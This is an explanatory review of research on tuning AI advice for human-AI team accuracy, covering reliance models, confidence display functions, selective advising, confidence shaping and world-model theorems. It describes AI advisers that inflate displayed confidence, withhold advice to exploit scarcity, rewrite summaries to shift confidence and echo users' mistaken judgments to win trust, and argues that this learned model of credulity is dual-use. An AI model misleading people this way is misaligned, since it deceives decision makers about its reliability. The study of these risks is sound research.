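# Optimizing AI Advice for Team Accuracy and the Learning of Human Credulity

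## The argument and the terms it uses

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Researchers have studied it in fields including medicine, lending and criminal justice. Developers usually try to make the system as accurate as possible on its own. Some researchers instead adjust the advice for its effect on the person, for example by changing how confident the system appears, so that the two together decide correctly as often as possible. Critics object that a system rewarded for this must learn what influences people and when, and that the same ability would help someone who wanted to mislead them.

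In what psychologists call a judge–advisor system, a person makes the decision and an adviser, here an AI system, only gives advice. For example, a doctor checks a lung scan for a blood clot and thinks there is none. The software then marks a clot and shows "80%" next to the mark. The doctor looks again and either changes the diagnosis or keeps it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments of this kind. Twenty of them asked people for an answer both before and after the advice, because researchers need the first answer to tell whether the advice changed anything.

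### Reliance, team accuracy and calibration

*Reliance* is how far a person's final decision follows the adviser's recommendation. It is a matter of behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis point out that the two can come apart: a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. *Overreliance* means following the adviser when it is wrong. *Underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. If the person's first answer and the advice differ, and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists under slightly different names:

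| First answer | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Correct reliance on the AI |

If the doctor saw a clot before the software marked one, the final diagnosis doesn't show whether the doctor relied on the software. Researchers differ in how they count such cases. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), for instance, counts any final decision that matches wrong advice as overreliance, including decisions the person would have made anyway. Reliance rates from different experiments are therefore often not comparable.

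The rates also vary with circumstances, even within one experiment. The question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) missed only 3.9% of their chances to be helped (underreliance), and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they started out right. But when one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer, underreliance rose to 64.5%.

*Team accuracy* is the share of the person's final decisions, made after seeing the advice, that are correct. Sixteen of the 22 experiments in the review measured it. As an invented example, suppose that out of 100 scans, the doctor and the software would both be right on 60, only the doctor on 10, only the software on 20, and neither on 10. A doctor who ignores the software gets 70 right, and one who always follows it gets 80. One who follows it in a random half of the disagreements gets 75 on average, which is worse than the software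 alone. A doctor who switched in exactly the right cases would get 90. These differences come entirely from how the doctor relies on the software, which is the same in every case.

Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often the adviser is right, so that advice marked "70%" is right 70% of the time. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a way of grouping the cases. Within each group, the stated probability must equal the average probability of the outcome. If all the scans are in one group, software that printed the overall rate of clots next to every scan would be calibrated, even though that number would not help distinguish one patient from another.

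*Displayed confidence* is the probability the adviser shows the person. It may differ from the adviser's internal estimate. The *display function* is the rule that converts the internal estimate into the displayed confidence. If the internal estimate is 70% and the screen shows 85%, the display function has added 15 percentage points.

### Why anyone would optimize for the team

A doctor shown an AI's calibrated confidence may still misread it, which is a problem for the seemingly obvious policy of showing the number and leaving the rest to the doctor. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge, from stated confidence alone, whether an AI's answers were correct. Using a statistical model of these judgments, they estimated that people initially took an AI that reported 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time. In the condition with undistorted confidence,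 people's accuracy rose with practice, from 62% in the first ten of fifty trials to 86% in the last ten. But after every trial they learned immediately whether the AI was right, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to find out or never find out.

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, restate an earlier proof by two of them that even when an AI's confidence is calibrated, a rational expert who trusts its high-confidence predictions more than its low-confidence ones may never reach the best possible decisions. Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the difficulty arises because the person knows things the AI does not. For example, a doctor has met the patient, but a confidence score calibrated only on the scan doesn't account for what the doctor learned in person.

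Information that the human and the AI both have causes a different problem. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) describe a physician who does not notice that an AI recommendation already takes the key test results into account, and so counts them again. In their mathematical model, this double counting can make decisions worse even when the advice is informative.

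Results across the field are consistent with this argument. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, and that the losses were in decision tasks. The analysis covered 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, according to MIT Sloan.

The most accurate adviser may not produce the best joint decisions. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, compare this to doubles tennis, where the best singles player is not necessarily the best partner. Their model assumes that a person either accepts the advice or solves the problem alone. A correct decision is worth 1, *a* is the person's own accuracy, *λ* is the value lost to the effort of solving the problem, and *β* is the penalty for a mistake. The person accepts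 the advice when the adviser's confidence is at least *a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*). For a person who is always right (*a* = 1), with *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, that threshold is 0.75. Below the threshold, the person ignores the advice, so its accuracy doesn't affect the team's result, and training can sacrifice some accuracy there to do better above the threshold.

On one artificial dataset, a simple classifier trained this way lost 16.5 percentage points of its own accuracy, but the team's expected score rose. The gains on real data were less solid. On hospital records, the score that Bansal and colleagues computed from actual right and wrong answers fell from 0.80 to 0.765.

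The person in that model follows a fixed rule and takes the stated confidence at face value. Real people react to how advice is presented, a trait that Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, call impressionability. They conclude that presentation is another thing to optimize. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, had already optimized the displayed confidence, and people's final answers improved.

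### The argument in four steps

The critics' argument starts from this kind of optimization.

1. Reward for steering reliance selects for information about what moves people. If the score depends on the person's final decision, and some displays change that decision more than others, a system that picks up these differences will outscore one that does not.
2. That information is about people, and not only about the task. A perfect reading of the scan is no guide to how a doctor will react to "80%" as opposed to "95%". To predict that, the system needs a *reliance model*: a learned function that predicts what a person will decide, given the case, the advice and the way the advice appears.
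3. The reliance model works for any *target decision*, meaning the decision that whoever optimizes the advice wants the person to make. It gives the likely effect of each display, and its owner can choose among the effects.
4. A benevolent objective governs how the system uses this knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. Rewarding correct decisions affects which display the system picks. It does not delete the predictions about the displays that would have led the doctor astray.

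On this argument, such a system learns human *credulity*, meaning how and under what conditions a message can change a person's belief or decision, whether or not the message is true. The conclusion is that this knowledge is *dual use*: it serves helpful and harmful ends without substantial change.

The helpful and harmful cases use nearly the same calculation. Suppose the software's internal estimate is a 70% chance of a clot, and let *m* be the predicted probability that the doctor will answer "clot" under a given display. If the doctor knows nothing the software does not, the expected team accuracy on this scan is 0.7*m* + 0.3(1 − *m*), or 0.3 + 0.4*m*. Accuracy rises with *m*, so maximizing it means choosing the display most likely to get the doctor to say "clot". Someone who wanted the doctor to miss the clot would use the same predictions and pick the display with the lowest *m*. The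 calculation changes if the doctor has information the software lacks, because the doctor's disagreement is then evidence, and a display that overrode it would lose some correct diagnoses.

Each step could be false. Simple trial and error with a few displays might raise team accuracy without producing anything that deserves to be called a model of people, in which case the second step fails. Gao and colleagues' work partly supports the third step. They train one model of outcomes and can then change the objective without retraining, by recalculating which action has the lowest predicted loss. But the objectives all come from a family chosen in advance, and each one measures errors against the truth plus the cost of consulting a person, so none of them makes a wrong answer the goal.

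Their guarantee is also relevant to the fourth step because it assumes past data in which every available action, including displays, appeared with some minimum frequency. A system that had only shown people helpful displays would have little data on misleading ones.

### Four senses of "general"

How worrying the conclusion is depends on how general the competence is, and "general" can mean several things here.

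It can mean general across target decisions, where the task, the people and the kind of display stay the same and only the desired answer changes. The third step is a claim of generality in this sense only.

It can also mean general across tasks. A reliance model learned on lung scans might predict how people respond to advice about skin cancer, or about loans. *Transfer* is how well what is learned from one task, group or medium works on another, and the four steps don't guarantee that it will be good.

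Generality across people is a separate matter, because people differ a great deal in how they respond to advice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced software that flags clots in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all. A model of the average radiologist would therefore have been wrong about many individuals. It would also have gone out of date if it had been based on the first year, because the overall rejection rate fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year.

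Finally, a competence can be general across means of influence, such as confidence figures, written explanations and conversations. These differ greatly, and a system that has only ever adjusted a confidence figure has had no practice at arguing.

Each of these senses needs separate evidence. An experiment that reverses the target decision on a single task doesn't show whether anything would transfer to a second task, and a reliance model that transfers from scans to loans might still be useless in conversation.

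### Competence, disposition and availability

Three further questions are easily confused: whether a system has a competence, whether it is disposed to use it, and whether somebody else could use it. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, lists the capability to manipulate, persuade or deceive under one heading and the tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways under another. A third heading covers the circumstances that could give other people access to a model, such as how its developer releases it or how easily someone could steal it.

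Experiments suggest that the separation matters in practice. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants talked with a language model that had a hidden goal, while a control group read information cards. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs and behaviour.

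*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats incentive and intent as separate dimensions of manipulation. The four steps concern incentive and competence. They do not require the system to have any intent, and they do not depend on the stronger claim that modelling people is already close to manipulating them. An adviser with no tendency to mislead anyone could still contain a reliance model that a thief or a new owner could use to steer people toward a different target decision.

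### Three replies

One reply is that reliance models stay narrow and capture how certain users react to a certain kind of display, but little about people in general. Another is that they stay tied to one task, so a model fitted to doctors reading lung scans would be useless for loans or elections. A third is that the system does learn about people, but that this learning should be confined to the *interface layer*, the part of the system that controls how the advice appears, which is separate from the part that produces the advice.

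## How a system learns to set displayed confidence from human responses

Vodrahalli and colleagues looked for a display function that would make people's final answers as accurate as possible. They recorded how about 250 people responded to advice, used the records to build a simulated person, and tuned the display function on the simulation before trying it on new people. Each stage is small enough to follow in detail, so the work is a good example of what such a system learns about people.

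### Recording responses to advice

There were four tasks, each with 32 two-choice questions. Participants identified the period of a painting, identified the American city in a photograph, judged whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or guessed someone's income level from census data. They answered by moving a pointer along a scale. The two ends stood for the two answers and the middle for complete uncertainty, so one movement recorded both the answer and how sure the person was. A marker showing the advice then appeared on the same scale, and the participant could move the pointer again. Participants earned more for being confident in a right answer and less for being confident in a wrong one.

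Vodrahalli and colleagues simulated the AI adviser by averaging the answers of an earlier group, who had worked without advice. The resulting advice was usually less confident on harder questions and roughly calibrated, with an average gap of about 7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

| Task | People | Responses | Changed after advice | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
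|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 68 | 2,176 | 52% | 63.7% | 75.5% |
| Cities | 79 | 2,528 | 56% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| Sarcasm | 49 | 1,567 | 35% | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Census | 50 | 1,600 | 48% | 70.1% | 73.6% |

After seeing the advice, people left the pointer where it was about half the time, so Vodrahalli and colleagues split the reliance model in two. An *activation model* predicts whether the person will change the answer at all. An *integration model* predicts how far and in which direction the answer will move if it changes.

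Each is a small neural network with the same 12 inputs. Five describe the first answer and the advice: the confidence of each, whether they agree, and combinations of the two. The other seven are the person's age, sex, education, self-rated social standing, programming experience, amount of AI use, and expectation of whether the AI or an average human will do better at the task.

Both networks did reasonably well on people whose data was not used to fit them. In more than 81% of pairs containing one response that changed and one that did not, the activation model assigned the higher probability of change to the one that changed. The integration model accounted for 73% of the variation in how far answers moved.

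The models learned mostly unsurprising patterns. People moved their answers furthest when confident advice contradicted them. When the advice agreed with them, confidence rose most among unsure people who saw confident advice. More worryingly, the activation model gave the highest chance of a change when the advice was confident and wrong, because most people started out right and such advice usually contradicted them.

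### Tuning the display

Vodrahalli and colleagues then froze both networks and turned to the display function. Let *p* be the adviser's internal confidence in one of the two answers, and let *A* be its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This is zero when *p* is 50%, positive above that and negative below. The standard formula for turning log-odds back into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−*A*)), would show people the internal confidence unchanged. The replacement has two adjustable numbers, *α* and *β*, neither of which can be negative:

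*g*(*A*) = 1/(1 + exp(−sign(*A*)(*α*|*A*| + *β*)))

Raising *α* widens the gap between confident and unconfident advice. Raising *β* adds a fixed amount of confidence to whichever answer the adviser already favours. (This *β* is unrelated to the penalty for mistakes in Bansal and colleagues' formula.) The sign term keeps the recommendation the same, so the function can change only how sure the adviser looks.

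Suppose the internal confidence is 0.60. Its log-odds are ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.405. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, the displayed confidence is also 0.60. With the illustrative values *α* = 1 and *β* = 1, the log-odds rise to 1.405, and the displayed confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−1.405)), or about 0.80. The same setting raises 0.90 to 0.96 and 0.51 to 0.74, so the increase is largest for the recommendations with the lowest internal confidence.

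To choose *α* and *β*, the optimization needs a score for each setting. It uses the logarithmic loss, which is −ln of the probability that a person gives to the correct answer, so lower is better. For each recorded case, the networks predict what the person would do under a given display, and the expected loss is

(1 − chance of a change) × loss of the first answer + chance of a change × loss of the predicted new answer

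In an invented example, a person is 60% sure of one answer, and the adviser is 60% sure of the other. The networks predict that displaying 60% has a 40% chance of moving the person to 50–50, and that displaying 80% has a 60% chance of moving the person to 65% in favour of the adviser's answer. If the adviser is right, the expected loss under the 80% display is 0.4 × 0.916 + 0.6 × 0.431, or 0.625. The same calculation gives the other three values.

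| | Expected loss with 60% shown | Expected loss with 80% shown |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 0.827 | 0.625 |
| Adviser wrong | 0.584 | 0.834 |

The exaggerated display helps when the adviser is right and does slightly more harm than that when it is wrong. With these numbers, it helps overall if the adviser is right in more than about 55% of such disagreements. The best setting therefore depends on both the adviser's accuracy and the predictions about the person.

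The real optimization averages this loss over all the recorded cases. Because both networks are smooth functions, a computer can work out how a tiny change in *α* or *β* affects the average, make the change that lowers it, and repeat. Other losses can be used, as Vodrahalli and colleagues point out. Where certain mistakes are very harmful, for example, the loss could penalize them more heavily.

### What happened with simulated and real people

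The optimization produced a large *β*, so displayed confidence jumps as soon as the adviser favors either answer, and no recommendation appears with low confidence.

For advice that was 79% accurate, the simulation predicted that the new display would raise final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points and make people change their answers about 9 percentage points more often. The predicted accuracy gain was 0.7 points for advice that was 75% accurate and 3.1 points for advice that was 85% accurate. The same frozen networks guided the tuning and produced these predictions, so any error in how they modeled people would have carried over into the predictions.

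Vodrahalli and colleagues also tested the modified display on real people. They recruited 50 people in the United States for each of the four tasks and randomly assigned each person the original or modified display. In nearly all the tasks, the modified display led to larger improvements in accuracy and confidence. People also changed their answers more often, by an average of 3.3%, which was well short of the forecast. The experiment was small, with roughly 25 people per display in each task. The overall accuracy gain was statistically significant (*p* = 0.009) in an analysis that also included a later group of British participants.

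Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that "in our experiments, the AI can mislead the user" by changing the confidence it displays. For example, a recommendation with a 60% chance of being right, shown as 80%, is wrong twice as often as the display implies. The researchers did not propose the method for practical use, and said they aimed to show the importance of modelling people when designing AI for them.

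People in the fitting study also got no feedback on individual questions, so they could not learn how often the adviser was wrong. Regular users of a real system might notice its errors and start to discount what it displays. In the reliance model, people respond the same way throughout, so it does not capture this change.

### How much the system learned about people

The networks contain much more information about people than the display function does. Each network has about 600 adjustable weights, while the display function has two numbers, which are the same for everybody. A participant's age or education affected those two numbers only as part of an average. Once tuned, the display function runs without the networks.

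The two numbers may amount to little more than a rule to show more confidence because people underuse good advice. In the US experiment, the advice on paintings was right 90% of the time, whereas people in the fitting study were right 64% of the time on their own. For cities, the figures were 87% and 71%. Almost anything that made people follow such advice more often would have made them more accurate. The gap was much smaller for sarcasm (78% against 73%) and census incomes (78% against 70%), and so were the gains from the modified display.

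The instructions may also have led people to underuse the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues told people in the fitting study that the advice was about 80% accurate. Anyone told the same figure in the later experiment would have had good reason to give the art adviser too little weight.

A further experiment on paintings supports the simple reading. Vodrahalli and colleagues divided 100 new participants among four displays. One showed the same very high confidence next to every recommendation, however unsure the adviser was, so designing it required no model of how people respond to advice. With this constant display, accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points after the advice, compared with 12.8 for the learned display and 10.2 for the original one. After an adjustment for differences in people's first answers, the gains were 29.1 points for the constant display and 28.5 for the learned one.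 Vodrahalli and colleagues still preferred the learned display because it got more people to change their answers. The groups had only 23 to 28 people each, too few to rule out a modest advantage either way.

The lesson seems to apply beyond these tasks. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues that found that underreliance was more common than overreliance, although this varied a lot with context. A designer who had read that review could have guessed the direction of the adjustment without collecting data.

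Knowing more about each person could help, though. Vodrahalli and colleagues also analyse a hypothetical person who adopts advice only if it looks at least 10 percentage points more confident than they feel. Suppose this person is 70% sure of an answer, and the adviser is 75% sure of the opposite one. The person ignores the advice if it is shown at 75% but adopts it if it is shown at 81%. If the 70% and 75% figures are both calibrated, adopting it lowers the expected loss from 0.61 to 0.57. Someone who was only 60% sure would adopt the advice at 75%, without any exaggeration. The ideal display therefore varies with the person's own confidence and stubbornness, and for some people it would understate the adviser's confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues write that with perfect knowledge of how an individual uses advice, they could correct exactly for that person's biases, but their actual display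 function doesn't attempt this.

### Team-utility training

Other ways of optimizing for the team differ a great deal in how much information about the person they require. The training method that Bansal and colleagues had published two years earlier needs the least. It retrains the adviser itself and leaves the display honest. With the symbols from the previous section (so that *β* is again the penalty for a mistake), and with *h* as the probability that the adviser gives to the correct answer, the team's expected score on a case is

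- (1 + *β*)*h* − *β*, if the adviser is confident enough for the person to accept the advice;
- (1 + *β*)*a* − *β* − *λ*, if the person solves the problem alone.

If the person is always right (*a* = 1), *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, an accepted case scores 2*h* − 1 and any other case scores 0.5. An adviser that assigns 90% probability to the right answer scores 0.8 when its advice is accepted, and one that assigns 90% to the wrong answer scores −0.8. Training raises the average score by moving cases that the adviser gets right above the acceptance threshold.

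The score is flat below the threshold. Randomly initialized classifiers were unsure about most cases, so small changes did not improve their score and training made no progress. Bansal and colleagues therefore had to start from a classifier they had already trained for accuracy.

The method uses only two numbers about the person: how accurate they are and how much effort a decision takes. The third number, the penalty, depends on the task. Bansal and colleagues chose the values themselves and tested no human subjects. The benefit of training for the team depends on these values. On a set of credit applications, it raised the expected score by 0.133 if the person was 80% accurate, but by only 0.013 if the person was perfect. In the second case, the adviser ended up with low confidence on every application, which left every decision to the person.

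### Learning when to advise

An adviser can also influence decisions by withholding advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked people to estimate the risk that a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. A learned policy then used the case, the person's estimate and the algorithm's estimate to decide whether to show the algorithm's.

Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 earlier predictions by 250 people. They labeled each one "advise" if the algorithm had come closer to the truth than the person, and "do not advise" otherwise. The policy therefore relies on the person's current answer and on how often people err when they give similar answers in similar cases. It does not predict how anyone will react to the advice. Noti and Chen also kept the risk algorithm separate, so that training would not reward it for biasing its estimates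 to influence people.

In the experiment, 1,096 people each judged 50 defendants. The learned policy made the right choice between showing and withholding advice 74% of the time. Always advising would have been right 42% of the time. On a score that penalizes large errors most, people with the learned policy scored 0.781, compared with 0.770 for people who always saw the advice and 0.719 for people who never did. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. Although their scores improved, people with the learned policy also rated 51% of the defendants who broke their terms as low risk, up from 42% with constant advice.

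When their own figure differed from the algorithm's, people who saw advice only on selected cases adopted the algorithm's exact figure 74% of the time, compared with 31% for people who saw advice on every case. Better timing could explain part of this gap, but even among people who received advice at random moments, those who happened to get less of it followed it more closely. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. Their policy benefited from it without having any information about it. A system trained on people's final decisions could learn to withhold some advice because people then follow the rest more closely.

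Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, do build in a prediction of how the person will react. Their system learns a set of if–then rules for one particular expert, and it needs four kinds of information about that expert:

- past decisions, which reveal where the expert tends to go wrong;
- the expert's stated confidence in those decisions;
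- a record of which contradictory recommendations the expert accepted, from which the system learns to predict acceptance;
- how much effort the expert will put up with in order to reconcile advice with their own judgment.

Past decisions alone would not be enough, because how confident people are predicts whether they will accept advice much more reliably than whether they are right. Training weights each potential mistake by the chance that the expert would accept the advice, and adds a penalty whenever the advice contradicts the expert. The resulting rules concentrate on cases where the expert is likely to be wrong and likely to accept the advice.

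Wolczynski and colleagues tested the system only on simulated experts. One of them accepted advice when they didn't need it and rejected it when they did. On credit decisions, this expert was wrong 22% of the time alone and 41% of the time with an ordinary adviser. The new system gave this expert no advice, so the error rate stayed at 22%. These results assume that the system can predict perfectly whether an expert will accept advice. Its advantage shrank as the predictions became less accurate, and disappeared at between 60% and 85% accuracy, depending on the setting.

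### Changing how sure the person feels

If confident people resist advice, a designer could try to change their confidence. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) propose lowering people's confidence when the AI is right and raising it when the AI is wrong. They asked 121 people to predict share prices from short summaries of company earnings calls, then showed them an AI's prediction and let them revise. When the AI disagreed with them, people who felt sure of their answer switched 23% of the time, and people who felt unsure switched 42% of the time. People's confidence mattered more than the AI's stated accuracy, as unsure people followed an AI with a stated accuracy of 51% more often than confident people followed one with a stated accuracy of 80%.

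Such a system must predict how confident a given person will feel about a given case, and what would change that confidence. Takayanagi and colleagues made some progress on the first task. They used simple models to tell high from low confidence based on personal traits and the text of the summary. The models were right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 63% for traits or text alone. They suggest using the tone of the text to change confidence, because people felt more confident after reading a positive or negative version of a summary than a neutral one with the same facts. However, the correlation between the strength of the sentiment and confidence was weak, at 0.22.

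Takayanagi and colleagues overstate their findings when they report that shaping confidence could improve team performance by nearly 50%. People accepted correct advice in 28% of disagreements when they were confident and 41% when they were unsure, a relative difference of 48%. This is a difference in how often people followed the AI, not a gain in team accuracy, and nobody's confidence was changed to produce it. The calculation also assumes perfect control over how confident people feel. The system would also have to know when the AI is right to decide whether to raise or lower people's confidence.

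The proposal goes further than a display function in that it rewrites the evidence people read before they form their own opinion. In Takayanagi and colleagues' example, the system detects that a financial expert is losing confidence during a market shock and rewrites the news summary to restore it.

### Agreeing with people to earn their trust

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also links confidence to reliance. In 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI, people were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when they were more confident in their first answer (an odds ratio of 0.58 on a five-point scale).

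Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, turn this into a rule that an adviser can train against. A person whose confidence is above a personal threshold keeps their own answer. Below the threshold, the person follows the adviser with probability *r* and otherwise keeps their own answer. The probability *r* equals 1 minus the share of cases above the threshold in which the adviser contradicted the person.

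In an invented example, suppose that when a person is unsure, they are right 50% of the time and the adviser is right 80% of the time. If the adviser contradicts the person in 10% of the confident cases, *r* is 0.9, and the person's accuracy in the unsure cases is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50%, or 77%. If it contradicts them in 40% of the confident cases, *r* falls to 0.6 and accuracy in the unsure cases falls to 68%.

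Under this rule, contradicting a confident person does not change their mind and makes them less receptive later. So Amin and colleagues train two advisers: one to imitate the person's judgments, including mistaken ones, in cases where people feel sure, and another to predict the correct answer in cases where people feel unsure. For each new case, the system shows the more confident adviser's recommendation.

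"Optimizing AI Advice for Team Accuracy and the Learning of Human Credulity" reports a test of the pair on images of everyday objects such as gas pumps and parachutes, which people recognize easily, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. People alone were right 65.1% of the time. Team accuracy was 69.1% with an ordinary adviser, 70.9% with a single adviser trained on the reliance rule, and 75.1% with the pair. The pair alone was right 82.6% of the time, so someone who followed every recommendation would have done better than the team.

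The training requires a prediction of how confident people will feel about every image, an estimate of how their thresholds vary, and a theory of what makes them trust advice. To predict confidence, Amin and colleagues collected 4,644 human labels for 500 images in a pilot study and used them to train a network that predicts confidence for all the other images. Once trained, the pair can run without measuring anyone's confidence. The theory of trust is the least certain part, because no real person made a final decision with the pair's advice. The team decisions came from a simulation that followed the same reliance rule, so the experiment could not test whether agreeing with people in this way makes them more willing to follow the adviser.

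## Whether steering reliance requires a model of people

Vodrahalli and colleagues built their reliance model deliberately. The second step of the critics' argument depends on the stronger claim that a system rewarded for steering reliance must acquire a model of people even if nobody sets out to build one. But the system could instead learn to steer reliance by trial and error, without such a model.

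For example, the lung-scan software could present a finding as "70%", "85%" or "very likely". On each scan, it would pick one of these displays, later record whether the doctor's diagnosis was right, and update the doctor's average accuracy for that display. After a few hundred scans, it would mostly use the display with the highest average. Unlike a system with an explicit reliance model, it would never have to predict the doctor's answer.

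Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, similarly distinguishes a policy, which selects actions, from a world model, a learned representation of how an environment is structured or changes. Zhu writes that learning a policy doesn't necessarily involve an explicit world model, but that effective decisions often require capturing relevant parts of the environment implicitly. This claim is weaker than that of the critics, who say "must" rather than "often".

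Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem is usually stated as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", which seems to imply that steering reliance requires a model of people. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the theorem proves much less. Under strong assumptions, the theorem shows that a regulator that keeps its system as predictable as possible follows a fixed rule, and that rule could prescribe the same action in every situation. By this standard, even Vodrahalli and colleagues' constant display could count as a model of people.

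### Agents that can achieve many goals

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result. In their setting, an environment has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a fixed probability *P* of moving to each possible next state. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state eventually and another immediately afterwards, or a choice between several such sequences. The *goal depth* *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

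A *goal-conditioned agent* chooses an action based on a goal and the history so far. It has *failure rate* *δ* if, on every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best achievable chance. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and *δ* is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

In the advice setting, the doctor is the environment, the displays are the actions and the doctor's current decision is the state. One transition probability is the chance that a doctor who sees no clot will switch to "clot" when the software shows 85%. A full list of these probabilities, for every case and display, would be a reliance model.

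Theorem 1 states that the agent's policy fully determines an estimate of every transition probability, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

Suppose a display has a 50% chance of changing the doctor's mind, and *δ* is 0.1. At depth 2, the bound is √(0.5/0.9), or about 0.75, which is useless because a guess of 50% is never off by more than 0.5. At depth 51, the bound is √(0.5/45), or about 0.11. Longer goals can also make up for poor performance. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (*δ* = 0.9) has a bound of 0.10 at depth 501.

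Rare responses are an exception. If only 2% of doctors would react to a display in a particular way, the bound at depth 51 and *δ* = 0.1 is about 0.03, so the agent could treat that reaction as impossible and still meet the standard.

### Reading the model out of the policy

The proof works by extracting the model. Richens and colleagues give the agent a series of either-or goals and observe only its first action. In the lung-scan example, suppose the software gets 25 attempts to change a "no clot" to "clot" by showing 85%, which corresponds to a depth of 51. The software can succeed in either of two ways:

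- it first shows display A, and the doctor then switches in at most *k* of the 25 attempts;
- it first shows display B, and the doctor then switches in more than *k* of them.

The opening display matters only because it reveals which alternative the agent is pursuing. When *k* is small, more than *k* switches are likely, so a competent agent opens with B. As *k* rises, the agent changes to A near the median number of switches. If the true chance of a switch is 60%, an optimal agent changes at *k* = 15, and the estimate is (15 − 0.5)/25, or 58%. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to change at the same point, because opening with the wrong display at *k* = 14 or *k* = 15 would cut its chance of success by more than a quarter, and its failure rate allows a loss of only a tenth.

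Anyone who can set the agent's goals and watch its first move can carry out this procedure without seeing inside the agent. The theorem shows that the information is there, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The extraction worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. However, these agents chose their actions by planning with a learned model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour but provides no evidence that an agent without a model would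 develop one.

### How well a person fits the assumptions

Theorem 1 assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the agent sees the state in full. It also assumes that the agent is deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing given the same history and goal.

Finiteness is the easiest assumption to accept. Software can sort a doctor's answers into a few diagnoses and confidence levels, and the argument requires no finer description.

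The assumption of constant probabilities is much harder to accept, because people's responses to an adviser change with experience, as they did for Li and Steyvers's participants and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' radiologists. The extraction procedure needs many attempts at the same transition, but a doctor who has seen "85%" turn out wrong several times no longer responds to it with the same probabilities.

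One possible repair is to include the doctor's experience in the state, so that "has seen few errors" and "has seen many errors" are different states with their own fixed probabilities. But then the agent can't always get back to an earlier state. Doctors do forget things, but nothing the software displays will make them forget that it exaggerates.

The software also can't observe everything that matters about the doctor, such as trust or tiredness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only indirect signs of the true state, provided their goals still refer to true states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to represent the hidden probabilities. An adviser rewarded based on the diagnoses doctors enter is in this position. It could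 do perfectly well without representing how trust rises and falls, as long as trust didn't affect those diagnoses.

Cifuentes explains that the result under partial observability is less impressive than it sounds. Because the goals have no time limit, the agent can act at random after its first move until it returns to the right state. It only needs to work out which alternative is likelier. Cifuentes warns that a penalty for taking time might make the result false, and a working doctor would impose one.

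The same extension covers agents that act randomly, but the failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent with a rate of one half could toss a coin between the two alternatives every time and reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser, rising from 0.11 to 0.19 with 25 attempts, a true probability of 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1.

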